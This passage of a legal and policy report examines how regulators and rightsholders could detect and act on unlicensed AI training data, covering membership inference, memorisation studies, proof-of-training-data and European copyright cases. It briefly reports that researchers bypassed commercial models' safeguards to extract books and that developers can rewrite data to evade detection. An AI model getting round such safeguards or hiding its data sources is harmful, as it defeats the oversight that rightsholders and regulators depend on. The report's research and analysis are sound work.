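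A newspaper or novelist would still have trouble using *TianRui*, because published works are not trade secrets. Section 337 covers goods made abroad by a process patented in the United States, but it has no equivalent rule for copyright, so the imported article itself must infringe. An author could argue that training on pirated books is another kind of unfair act, but would have to show substantial injury to an American industry and explain why training that was lawful in Tokyo was unfair.

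*ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) created a larger obstacle. ClearCorrect made plastic aligners for straightening teeth. Staff in Pakistan designed each step of a patient's treatment on a computer and sent the files to Texas, where the company printed models of the teeth and shaped the aligners over them. Align, which makes Invisalign, persuaded the ITC that this infringed its patents, and the ITC ordered ClearCorrect to stop importing the files. The Federal Circuit overturned the order by two votes to one, holding that "articles" means "material things". Judge Pauline Newman argued in dissent that Congress had meant the law to cover new forms of trade. In 2016, the full court declined to rehear the case.

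The ITC therefore cannot stop a server in Shenzhen from answering American users or stop Americans from downloading an open-weight model. It could probably exclude a phone or robot with an infringing model stored inside. In *Comcast v. ITC* (2020), the same court upheld a ban on television boxes that infringed a patent only when customers used them with their phones. No later ruling appears to have overturned *ClearCorrect*, and Congress does not appear to have amended the statute. The ITC would have a harder time winning the argument today because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes.

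Congress can restrict digital products by other means. In 2024 it barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, but President Trump repeatedly delayed enforcing it. Also in 2024, the Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from selling or updating its antivirus software in the United States. Neither measure depended on how the product was made. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025 would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, whatever its training data. The TRAIN Act, another Senate bill, is closer to a provenance rule. It would let copyright owners subpoena training records, and if a developer refused to comply, courts would presume that it had copied the work. Neither bill appears to have passed.

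### A presumption against undocumented training data

A law based on the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) would presume that a model had been trained on unlawfully obtained data unless its supplier could show otherwise. The UFLPA applies its presumption to goods from Xinjiang, but training data comes from everywhere, so legislators would need a different trigger. They might list pirated collections such as Books3, along with developers known to have used them. If they applied the presumption to every model without full records, it would cover nearly the whole industry.

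A government enforcing such a ban would also have to decide who counts as the importer. It could be an American company that sells access to a Chinese model, or a cloud provider that hosts one. When a customer uses a foreign website directly, there is no importer, so the government would have to block the site or cut off payments to it.

The importer would need an index of every source, with crawl dates and any opt-outs in force at the time, and contracts for purchased data. It would also need digital fingerprints of the dataset files and training logs linking those files to the model on sale. It would need the same records for any earlier model the developer had built on. Even then, the index would not prove that no source was missing, and whether outsiders can check this is a separate technical problem.

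Reversing the burden of proof can make cheating unprofitable for the hypothetical developer from earlier, which would pay €30 million to obey and lose €200 million if punished. Suppose a regulator examines half of all models. If it has to prove each breach itself and succeeds one time in ten, a developer that cheats has a 5 per cent chance of punishment and an expected loss of €10 million, which is less than the cost of obeying. If developers must instead produce records, and four cheats in five cannot, the chance of punishment rises to 40 per cent and the expected loss to €80 million.

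Some honest developers will fail as well. If three in ten lack adequate records, an honest developer runs a 15 per cent risk of failing. Obeying then reduces the expected loss by (0.40 − 0.15) × 200 = €50 million, which is more than the €30 million it costs. If six in ten lack them, obeying saves only (0.40 − 0.30) × 200 = €20 million, and the developer does better to cheat. Records could easily be this poor at first. Even the Apertus team lacked the records to apply opt-outs to some of its image collections. A law that covered only models trained after a future date would give developers time to start keeping records.

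There are far fewer leading AI developers than clothing suppliers, so regulators could examine every major model, an advantage over customs officers. But a banned input is much harder to remove from a model than from a physical product. When a German carmaker found a part from a listed supplier in cars bound for the United States, customs let the company hold the cars in port and replace the part. A developer that finds a pirated library in its training data may have to train the model again. If it has already published the weights, an exclusion order will not recover the copies people have downloaded.

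The United States would also be holding foreigners to a rule it has not applied to itself. Forced labour, by contrast, is illegal in America too, and world trade rules expressly allow countries to ban the products of prison labour. A ban on foreign models trained on unlicensed text would be difficult to defend while the Justice Department argues that such training is fair use at home. In 1989 a trade panel found that Section 337 treated imports worse than American goods, and Congress amended it five years later. A ban limited to models trained on pirated collections would be easier to justify, although American judges have disagreed about how much a pirated source matters.

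## Whether outsiders can tell what a model was trained on

A trained model consists of billions of numbers and includes no list of its sources. An inspector cannot identify which numbers came from a particular book. Anyone who suspects a developer of using a text without permission must either infer it from the model's behavior or get the developer to produce records. How well these two methods work determines *d*, the chance of detection in the compliance condition.

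### Membership inference

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training on a text usually makes the model assign slightly higher probabilities to that text's tokens. Membership inference uses these probabilities to guess whether a text was in the training set. But a model can also assign high probabilities to predictable texts it was not trained on, such as a standard lease. Better tests therefore compare the model's probabilities with those of a reference model that is as similar as possible but was not trained on the text.

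Researchers often grade a test by its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unused one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, argued that this kind of average hides the important measure, how many training items a test catches while almost never flagging an unused one. Most earlier tests did badly by that standard. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests often flag items that merely resemble the training data. They pointed out that a developer on trial could discredit an auditor by running the auditor's test on such items.

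Many later tests on language models barely beat guessing on comparable texts, although they had seemed to do better, with AUCs of about 0.8. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* that the evaluations with these higher scores compared text from before a model's training cutoff with text from after it, and the two differ in more than whether the model was trained on them. On several such collections, classifiers that never used the model could beat the tests.

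Hayes and colleagues trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, to find out whether earlier tests had done poorly because they used too little compute. Their stronger test beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 under ordinary training conditions and was only 0.553 for the largest model. The test worked better when training data was repeated. When they trained a small model twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

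*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tried 18 tests on models of up to 32 billion parameters, using texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. The best tests had an average score of 0.68. Scores improved as models grew to 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, so the largest models may not be much easier to test.

The cleanest experiment so far is by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, after inserting one document chosen at random from each of 7,814 pairs of similar documents. The institute's own model, trained on the same data in the same order but without the insertions, served as a nearly ideal reference that no real investigator would have.

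For documents inserted once, the test's AUC was 0.767. Yet at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of unused documents, it caught only 3.8 per cent of the used ones, or 5.0 per cent when Banaei and colleagues combined it with a second score. It caught about 41 per cent of research papers inserted four times and 79 per cent of those inserted eight times, though each figure comes from only about 100 pairs. The test did better on short question-and-answer posts, catching 52 per cent after a single insertion when the threshold was set for such posts alone.

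### One text and a thousand texts

Suppose a test flags 5 per cent of the texts a developer used and 1 per cent of those it did not, which is close to the combined result above. An author who starts from even odds tests one story, and the test flags it. The probability that the developer used it is now

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01) = 83 per cent

That still leaves one chance in six that the accusation is false. If the author had reason to think the developer used only one such story in a hundred, the flag would raise the probability from 1 per cent to just under 5. If the test does not flag the story, the probability only falls from 50 per cent to 49.

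A publisher with 1,000 articles is much better placed. It should expect about 10 flags if the developer used none of them and about 50 if it used them all. The chance of getting at least 50 by luck alone is less than one in a billion billion. If the developer used only 200 of the articles, the publisher should expect 18 flags (200 × 0.05 + 800 × 0.01), and luck alone would produce at least that many about once in 70 attempts. In either case, the publisher would have good evidence that the developer used its articles, but could not tell which ones.

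This calculation assumes that the articles are independent and that the 1 per cent error rate holds for them. A developer's lawyers would attack both assumptions. If many of the articles repeat the same agency copy, the test's errors on them will coincide, and the 1,000 articles will amount to far fewer independent tests. The publisher also has to measure the error rate on texts of the same kind that the model was not trained on. If the true rate for its house style is 5 per cent, 50 flags is the number to expect from a model that had not been trained on the articles.

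Mismatched texts can easily cause an error that large. In Banaei's experiment, training on some scientific papers made the model better at predicting scientific papers in general. The gain on papers it had never seen was nearly twice the additional gain from training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 unused papers with unused question-and-answer posts, the test wrongly classed the papers as training data more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Shi and colleagues found that mismatched texts could shift a test's AUC by up to 0.42.

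Banaei and colleagues needed only 13 pairs of matched texts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a collection had been used, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. They needed 14 pairs with a reference model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when the reference was the published version of OLMo from before the final stage of training.

Pooling weak evidence like this is called dataset inference. *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) describes a procedure that combines several membership tests over about 1,000 texts. On models with 12 billion parameters, the procedure separated used from unused parts of the Pile, a public training collection. The p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if the developer had not used the texts, were always below 0.1, but a court would probably want a much lower value.

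This procedure requires the claimant to supply an equivalent set of texts that the developer could not have seen. The Pile came with one, but a newspaper has published almost everything it has finished, and its rejected drafts are probably too poor to be equivalent to its articles. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (2026), which concerns image models, reports that a trusted set of unused data is typically unavailable in real audits. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes generating the comparison texts with a model. However, Naseh and Mireshghallah (2025), in *Synthetic Data Can Mislead Evaluations*, found that membership tests tend to mistake machine-written text for training data. Articles that a developer did use might therefore look unused when compared with synthetic texts.

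### Planted markers

A publisher that plans ahead can avoid searching for matching texts. It generates 1,000 random strings of characters, hides one in its web pages and keeps the other 999 private. If the developer never used the pages, each string is equally likely to get the highest probability from the model, so the published string has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first, whatever the publisher's house style.

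*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that ordinary membership tests cannot support an accusation, because nobody can soundly establish how often they give false positives. It makes exceptions for random markers, watermarked data and the recovery of actual training text. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) develops the marker test and adds that a model will not memorise word for word a document that appears only a few times.

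Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, planted invented passages in books as markers and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on the books. They could detect only longer passages repeated a large number of times, with an AUC of 0.75. Developers routinely delete repeated text before training, so they may remove such markers without looking for them. Adding markers also does not help with works that a developer has already collected.

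*Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a subtler method, which watermarks a whole dataset with a private key and looks for signs of the watermark in a model's answers. It tests for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller round of training, so it is little help in detecting a newspaper archive among the trillions of tokens used in initial training.

### Memorised passages

If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage from even one text, that can be enough to prove it was trained on that text. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce that much text by chance if it wasn't trained on it.

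Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, tested 14 models on 200 books from Books3, a collection of pirated books. Moving through each book in small steps, they gave the model 50 tokens at a time and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if this probability was at least one in 1,000. As a check, they ran the same procedure on books published after the models' training. In one of these books, no passage came within a factor of a trillion of the threshold, except the copyright notice and some popular quotations.

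Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter book, but most of the models tested had memorised little or nothing of most of the books. No model had memorised more than about 0.4 per cent of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, the lead plaintiff against Meta, even though Meta had trained on Books3, which included it. Failing to recover a text from a model therefore does not show that the developer left it out of the training data.

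The study also covered two Chinese models. DeepSeek's V1 67B had memorised about 3.9 per cent of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B about 5.8 per cent, compared with 49.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. Cooper and colleagues conclude from distinctive passages in several books that both companies very likely trained on at least parts of some of those books. They needed only the published weights, so neither company had to cooperate.

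Recovering a passage from a model does not show where the developer got it. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, yet Phi 4 could reproduce lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama that one of the test books quotes. Many websites carry the same lines. To enforce a provenance rule aimed at pirated libraries, investigators would also need evidence of the source, such as download records.

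*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial services in August and September 2025. The researchers counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 76.8 per cent of the first Harry Potter book and xAI's Grok 3 produced 70.3 per cent when simply asked. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced 95.8 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 produced 4.0 per cent after the researchers bypassed the models' safeguards. Most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. A safeguard that stops a model from reciting novels protects authors' sales, but it also hides evidence that the developer trained it on them.

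Claimants can overstate this kind of evidence. Another paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, reported that commercial models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books after fine-tuning. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, in output roughly 100 times as long as the book. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* did not test books the models could not have seen. Cooper, who worked on both of the book studies above, accepts that the longest matches, of several hundred words, are genuine. Cooper wrote the critique because prospective plaintiffs were asking about the paper and hoped to cite it in court.

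### Verified training records

A developer's records could show much more directly what a model was trained on, if an inspector could trust them. Kyrychenko and colleagues note that European officials currently trust a developer's account of how it filtered its data unless somebody reports an infringement.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, propose what they call proof-of-training-data. The developer gives an inspector its training data, its code and its checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The inspector then makes three kinds of check:

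- The developer must derive the model's random starting values and the order of its data from a digital fingerprint of the whole dataset. If it later changes even one document in its declaration, the fingerprint produces a different order, which no longer fits the checkpoints.
- A model fits a text unusually well just after training on it. The inspector takes a sample of the data and looks for this effect at the checkpoint where it should appear.
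- The inspector repeats selected stretches of training and compares the results with the developer's checkpoints.

With a 1 per cent sample, the new checks use about 1.3 per cent as much computing power as the original training run. Repeating stretches of training takes additional computing power and requires suitable hardware. In experiments on a small model, repeating the training exposed a developer who had secretly added 5 per cent of data from another source to one stretch.

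A smaller addition confined to a few stretches of training could escape detection, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations. This is because even an enormous pirated library can be a small share of the training data. At an assumed 100,000 words each, the 480,000 books in the Anthropic settlement come to about 65 billion tokens, or 0.4 per cent of the 15 trillion in the first Apertus run. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, because the data does not exist until training is under way.

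The developer would have to reveal its most valuable secrets to the inspector. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) predicts that commercial developers will hesitate to do this. It also warns that a developer could train on private data first and approved data afterwards, so the records have to start from the model's random initial values. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests protecting secrets by giving the inspector only digital fingerprints of the files, while a neutral computing cluster that both sides trust checks the files themselves. Washington and Beijing would have to agree on who would build and guard that cluster.

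### Open weights, closed services and rewritten text

Open weights help investigators most. Anyone who downloads a model can calculate the probabilities it assigns to a text, repeat a test as often as necessary and keep a copy for use in court. Further training to turn the model into a chatbot does not erase the evidence; in Banaei's experiment, 89 per cent of the average effect survived. But DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights without the training data, so an outsider could not build a close reference model and would probably need far more than the 13 pairs of texts that were enough for OLMo.

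Commercial services often return a model's words without their probabilities. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) describes a test that needs only the words, but the investigator must be able to fine-tune the model and must have texts known not to have been used in training. The provider can refuse to allow fine-tuning or withdraw the model. Anthropic had withdrawn Claude 3.7 Sonnet from its chat service by late November 2025, less than three months after Ahmed and colleagues reported their results to the company.

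Developers can also rewrite texts before training on them. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) finds that tests using the original wording may then fail. It proposes searching for a rewriting style that the model responds to more strongly, which improved detection in its experiments. Even a change of file format weakens the evidence. When Banaei and colleagues trained on the source files of scientific papers and tested with text from the PDFs, they measured only about a third of the effect. A developer still has to copy a text to rewrite it, so rewriting would still breach a rule against copying, even though it leaves less evidence.

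Synthetic data can further hide where a model's training data came from. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (2025) studied image models trained on artificial substitutes for private pictures. With some methods, membership tests rarely succeeded even though the substitutes looked almost identical to the originals. A language model trained on another model's summaries of a novel might reproduce the plot even though its developer never copied the book. The best evidence might then be in the account records of the company that provided the other model.

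### If a state refuses inspection

If Beijing barred its developers from showing training records to foreigners, proof-of-training-data would be impossible, with or without a neutral cluster. Investigators could still test published weights and any service sold abroad, and look for markers planted in advance. Websites would have logs of crawler visits, though developers can disguise their crawlers. Former employees and leaked files might provide further evidence. Investigators could not test a model that a military laboratory kept to itself.

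How much this matters depends on who is testing the model. The hypothetical developer from earlier complies if the chance of detection is above 15 per cent. A novelist with one book and a membership test that catches 5 per cent of used texts would not deter the developer, but a publisher with 1,000 articles, downloadable weights and good comparison texts probably would. Authors could improve their chances of detecting use by testing their books together.

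The evidence is also weakest for obscure books, which may be the ones that benefit a developer most. Models seldom memorise them, but Jia and Nagaraj found that pirated copies helped most with these books.

If a regulator reversed the burden of proof, as American customs does with cotton, it could keep a model off the market simply because the developer refused to open its records. But the regulator would still need a way to check the records of a developer that agreed to open them.

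## Copyright suits over models trained in another country

An author who can prove that a developer trained a model on their book must still show that the training broke a law the court can apply. Copyright is territorial, so copying on a server in Virginia cannot infringe British copyright, even if the developer's head office is in London. Rightsholders have tried to get around this limit by arguing that the finished model is itself a copy, by asking a European court to apply American law, and by pressing legislators to control what developers may sell.

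### Getty Images v. Stability AI

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from written descriptions. Stability is based in London, so its money was within reach, unlike Clearview's when European regulators pursued it. Getty's problem was where the model had been trained. Tobitt (2025) reports that Getty withdrew its training claim during the trial, admitting that it had no evidence that Stability had trained the model in Britain. The judge, Joanna Smith, later had the court's order record that she had not ruled on that claim, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*. The case therefore does not establish that training in Britain would have been lawful.

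Getty kept a second claim, about imports. British law forbids a business to import or distribute an "infringing copy" if it knows, or has reason to believe, that the copy infringes. For goods made abroad, the court asks whether making them in Britain would have infringed copyright. This stops a pirate from printing books in a country with weak laws and shipping them to Britain. *Getty Images v Stability AI* (Adde, 2026) describes Getty's argument that Stable Diffusion's weights (the model's parameters) were an infringing copy under this test. If Smith had agreed, Britain would have had a provenance rule for AI models without Parliament passing one.

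In her judgment of November 4, 2025, Smith accepted part of the argument. She held that an "article" can be intangible, so a file of weights can qualify. The American appeals court in *ClearCorrect* had decided the opposite about the same word in a different statute. But Smith also held that an infringing copy must at some point contain a copy. An earlier English case had treated a games console's memory chip as an infringing copy for as long as it held part of a game. Stable Diffusion's weights had never held Getty's photographs, and by the end of the trial Getty was not arguing that they had. *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* (Sookman, 2025) reproduces the passage in which Smith says it is not enough that Stability copied the photographs while making the model.

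Getty won on a few trade mark points because some generated pictures carried its watermarks. The law firm CMS describes these wins as narrow and historic.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, and the Court of Appeal does not appear to have ruled yet. Getty maintains that an article can be an infringing copy without ever having contained a copy of the work. Taylor Wessing (2026) points out that even if Getty wins, only the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion enters the country. The web version runs on servers abroad and sends British users only pictures, so presumably nobody imports the weights.

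In that case, a Chinese developer's open-weight model could infringe in Britain, while a closed model serving British users from Shenzhen would not. The easiest company to sue would often be a British one that had built the open model into its own product, but it could argue that it had no reason to suspect a problem with the training.

### Memorised lyrics and the location of the model

A week after Smith's judgment, a court in Munich found that a model did contain copies. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, had sued OpenAI over lyrics by nine German authors. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), GEMA argued that ChatGPT recited large parts of the lyrics word for word in answer to simple questions. The judges concluded that the lyrics were stored in the model's parameters. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement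 of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the model often gave the tokens of memorised lyrics probabilities close to 100 per cent. EU law gives authors control over reproduction "by any means and in any form", so the stored lyrics counted as copies even though nobody could read them in the parameters.

OpenAI relied on the text and data mining exception. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) reports that the judges thought the exception covered the copying needed to assemble training data but not training the model itself. They reasoned that a lyric that remains in the finished model no longer serves any analysis.

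Under this reasoning, GEMA did not need to show where OpenAI had trained its models. A company that puts a copy of the model on a server in Germany also puts a copy of the lyrics there, and German law governs that act wherever the training took place. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* reports that the court told OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and to stop storing them on any infrastructure in Germany. The case is now before Munich's higher regional court.

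The English and German judgments conflict less than their results suggest, because Smith was ruling on a model that, on the evidence before her, held no copies. A British novelist whose book a model can reproduce would have a better case than Getty had. But most models memorise little of most books, and the Munich reasoning gives the writers of those books no claim, however much the training may have gained from their work.

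A developer can also comply with the German ruling at little cost. It can move its model off German servers and serve German users from another country. A signal in optical fibre takes about a tenth of a second to travel from Frankfurt to Singapore and back, which few chatbot users would notice. The developer must also stop the chatbot from reciting the lyrics, because, as CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* explains, the court treated the output as a separate infringement. It can do that with a filter, without retraining the model or paying for the training data.

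### American training before a German court

GEMA's next case did cover the training. Suno, an American company, runs a service that generates songs on request. According to the judgment of Munich Regional Court I (2026), dated July 31, Suno trained its model in the United States on millions of complete recordings. It took the disputed songs from YouTube by bypassing a technical barrier against downloading. An outside provider kept copies of the model on servers in Germany so that it would respond faster to German users.

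GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, title and style of six songs into Suno, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", and it returned recordings that resembled the originals. They entered the same request 176 times for one song and four times for another, and GEMA chose the results that showed the infringement most clearly. The court still found that Suno's model had memorised the songs and that the copies on German servers infringed German copyright.

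The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training in the United States. Each breach can bring a fine of up to €250,000. Bristows' *GEMA v Suno* calls the decision the first European ruling to hold that training entirely outside the EU can lead to copyright liability in Germany.

According to SKW Schwarz's *KI-Flash* (2026), the judges applied American law, rather than German copyright law, to the copying done in America and decided that it was not fair use. The first American appeals ruling on AI training, in the Ross case, came two months later.

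Courts sometimes apply another country's copyright law. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court allowed Lucasfilm to sue a British prop maker in England for infringing American copyright in *Star Wars* helmets. But Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* explains that the German route is open only to collecting societies, and only for foreign acts linked to a German case, which rules out a newspaper suing on its own.

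The judgment also penalizes the training less than Suno's other conduct. Suno must pay damages for storing the model, offering it and distributing altered songs in Germany since July 2023, but not for the copying in the United States. GEMA can enforce the ban on that copying before any appeal is over if it deposits €150,000 as security. If Suno ignored the ban, though, German authorities would face the same obstacle as Clearview's regulators.

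If a collecting society brought a similar claim over training in Shenzhen, judges following the same method would apply Chinese law, which is unsettled on the question. For training in Tokyo, they would apply Japan's exception and probably find nothing unlawful. The *Suno* ruling therefore lets a court examine foreign training, but a developer can still choose which law applies by choosing where to train.

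### Like Company v. Google

The EU's Court of Justice, whose interpretation of EU law binds the German courts, is considering its first generative AI case. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claims that Google trained Gemini on its articles and that the chatbot repeated them to users. One article reported a singer's wish to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton. Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, reports that Gemini's summary gave the dimensions of a dolphin pool that the article did not mention. Like Company relies on a separate EU right that press publishers have over online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

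In April 2025, a Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two of them about training. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar recommended, in a non-binding opinion, that the Court decline to answer those two. The Court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), gives two reasons: nothing shows that Google trained on the articles at issue, and training is not an "online use" of them.

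Szpunar added that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works. *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out the limits. A developer must have lawful access, so it may not collect from obvious pirate sites or bypass technical protection, and it must respect machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt. Suno's downloads from YouTube seem to fail the lawful access condition. Szpunar's opinion is harder to reconcile with the ruling against OpenAI, in which the Munich judges held that the exception does not cover training itself. The Court of Justice could accept both by treating memorised works as a special case.

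The Court of Justice may well not rule on training abroad in this case. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, Szpunar (2026) discusses whether EU law can protect authors against training outside the Union, but he calls that part of the opinion hypothetical and warns that some of his views there are provisional. He considers the questions about Gemini's answers relevant, and thinks the publishers' right can apply to those answers without violating the principle of territoriality. In his view, an answer may infringe if the chatbot bypassed a paywall to reach the article, or if the answer follows the article's wording so closely that users no longer need the original. A publisher with such a claim would not have to prove where, or even whether, the developer trained on its work.

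The judges are now deliberating and have set no date for judgment.

A case about Anne Frank's manuscripts could also affect these suits, because it concerns which country's copyright law applies to a work put online. In recent years the Court of Justice has mostly asked which country a website is aimed at. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* reports that the Advocate General instead appeared to ask where people can access the site, which might make it easier to enforce copyright against models trained outside the EU. For example, a Chinese chatbot without a German-language version, euro prices or German advertising may not be aimed at Germany, but Germans can still use it.

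### The European Parliament's resolution

On March 10, 2026, the day the Court of Justice heard Like Company's case, the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 for a much broader approach. In a resolution, it asked that EU copyright law apply to generative AI offered in the EU wherever the developer trained it, and that noncompliant systems be kept off the European market.

The resolution is not law. Only the Commission can propose EU legislation, and its reply to the Parliament in July 2026 did not change developers' obligations either. The AI Act already partly does what the Parliament wants, because under Recital 106, part of its explanatory preamble, providers should respect EU copyright rules even if they train elsewhere.

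Copyright scholars have objected to that recital, and their objection applies more strongly to the resolution. MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025) reports that João Pedro Quintais, a copyright scholar in Amsterdam, thinks the recital creates more confusion than clarity. Releasing a model in Europe does not bring copying done in Japan under European law. If Europe could apply its own copyright law to that copying, so could every other country where the developer sold the model, and the same act in Tokyo could be lawful under one country's law and unlawful under another's.

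This is a strong argument against letting a French author sue for infringement of French copyright in Tokyo, but a weaker one against a market access condition. The EU could accept that the copying was lawful in Japan and still refuse to admit a model whose developer had ignored European opt-outs, much as it can refuse a car that was legal to build and drive in Japan. The American court in *TianRui* took the same view of imported railway wheels.

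The choice also affects who can enforce the rule and what authors can recover. If the Parliament extended copyright law itself, any author could sue and claim damages for each work. Under a market access condition, a regulator would decide whether the model could stay on sale, and authors would receive nothing unless the legislature provided for payment. Rightsholders have good reason to prefer extending copyright, but only a market access condition avoids a direct conflict with Japanese law.

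Both would have drawbacks for Europe. A ban would hurt European businesses that use the model as well as its developer, and Japan would probably object.

### Reaching a Chinese developer with no European assets

The cases and the resolution use three different facts to connect a foreign developer to the law a court or regulator wants to apply.

| Legal hook | Example | How a developer can avoid it | Effect on a Chinese developer with no European assets |
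|---|---|---|---|
| Place of copying | Getty's withdrawn claim, the American training in *Suno* | Train where the law is permissive | Very little, because Chinese law would apply and a European court would struggle to collect |
| Location of the model | Both GEMA cases | Keep the model on servers elsewhere | Little directly, but European companies that host its weights could be liable |
| Place of sale | The Parliament's resolution | Leave the market | It loses its European sales |

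The hypothetical developer from earlier would pay €30 million to comply, and a proven breach would cost it €160 million in lost profit plus a €40 million fine, so it would comply if the chance of detection were above 15 per cent. If it has no European assets and nobody can collect the fine, a sales ban would still cost it €160 million, and the threshold would rise only to 30 ÷ 160, or about 19 per cent. A damages award of €200 million without a ban would cost it nothing, because nobody could collect that either.

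Under the rule about the model's location, the developer has a third choice, which is to move its servers out of Germany and filter the model's output. If this costs €1 million, the developer will do it and save the other €29 million. The songwriters' lyrics will no longer be on German servers or in the model's answers, but the developer will keep training as before.

Jurisdiction based on the place of sale is therefore the only kind likely to change how such a developer trains, and only if the sales ban works. Customers may get round the ban, as some Italians could by using DeepSeek's website. If the developer then loses only half its sales, its loss falls to €80 million, and it will comply only if the chance of detection is at least 37.5 per cent.

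Open weights are harder to control through sales, because the developer may earn nothing from people who download them. But a German cloud company that hosts a Chinese model has assets in Germany and makes its own copy of the weights there. Under the Munich reasoning, if the model has memorised protected works, their owners can sue the cloud company without finding the developer. Cooper and colleagues' evidence of memorisation in DeepSeek and Alibaba models makes such a claim plausible. The host would probably drop the model rather than fight, or demand that the developer cover its losses. A developer that wants European companies to build on its model would then have a commercial reason to prevent memorisation, although it could do so by deleting repeated text from its training data, without licensing any of it.

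## The European disclosure rule and Chinese developers

The European Union already requires companies to disclose information about their training data as a condition of offering AI models in its market. Article 53 of the AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it trained the model, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2, 2026. Four Chinese companies have published accounts of their training data under the Act, including DeepSeek, which told Italian officials in January 2025 that European law did not apply to it.

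### What Article 53 requires

The European Commission's *Article 53* page lists four main duties. A provider must keep technical documentation for officials and give information to businesses that build on its model. It must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including opt-outs, and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* explains that the provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it in the EU under its own name.

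Open-source developers are exempt from the first two duties if their licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and they publish its weights. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a training summary. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Under the Act, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six calculations per active parameter for each training token. DeepSeek's V3 has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, a third of the threshold. Tencent's Hy3 Preview has 21 billion active parameters, according to Caixin's *Tech Brief (April 24)* (2026), so Tencent would have needed about 79 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Some leading Chinese models may therefore qualify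 for the exemption, but their developers must still publish a summary.

Providers must use a six-page template that the Commission's AI Office published in July 2025. They tick a size range for each kind of data, name the large public datasets they used, and say whether they bought data, collected it from users or generated it with other models. They must also name their crawlers. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, says providers must also list the websites that supplied the most data. For a large company, that means the top 10 per cent of domains by volume.

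These duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise anyone until August 2026. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to publish a summary. A separate Code of Practice sets out ways to comply with the copyright duty. Clifford Chance's *Copyright compliance under the EU AI Act for GPAI model providers* (2025) notes that the code is voluntary while the summary template is mandatory. A provider that does not sign the code must show the Commission that it has another adequate way of complying.

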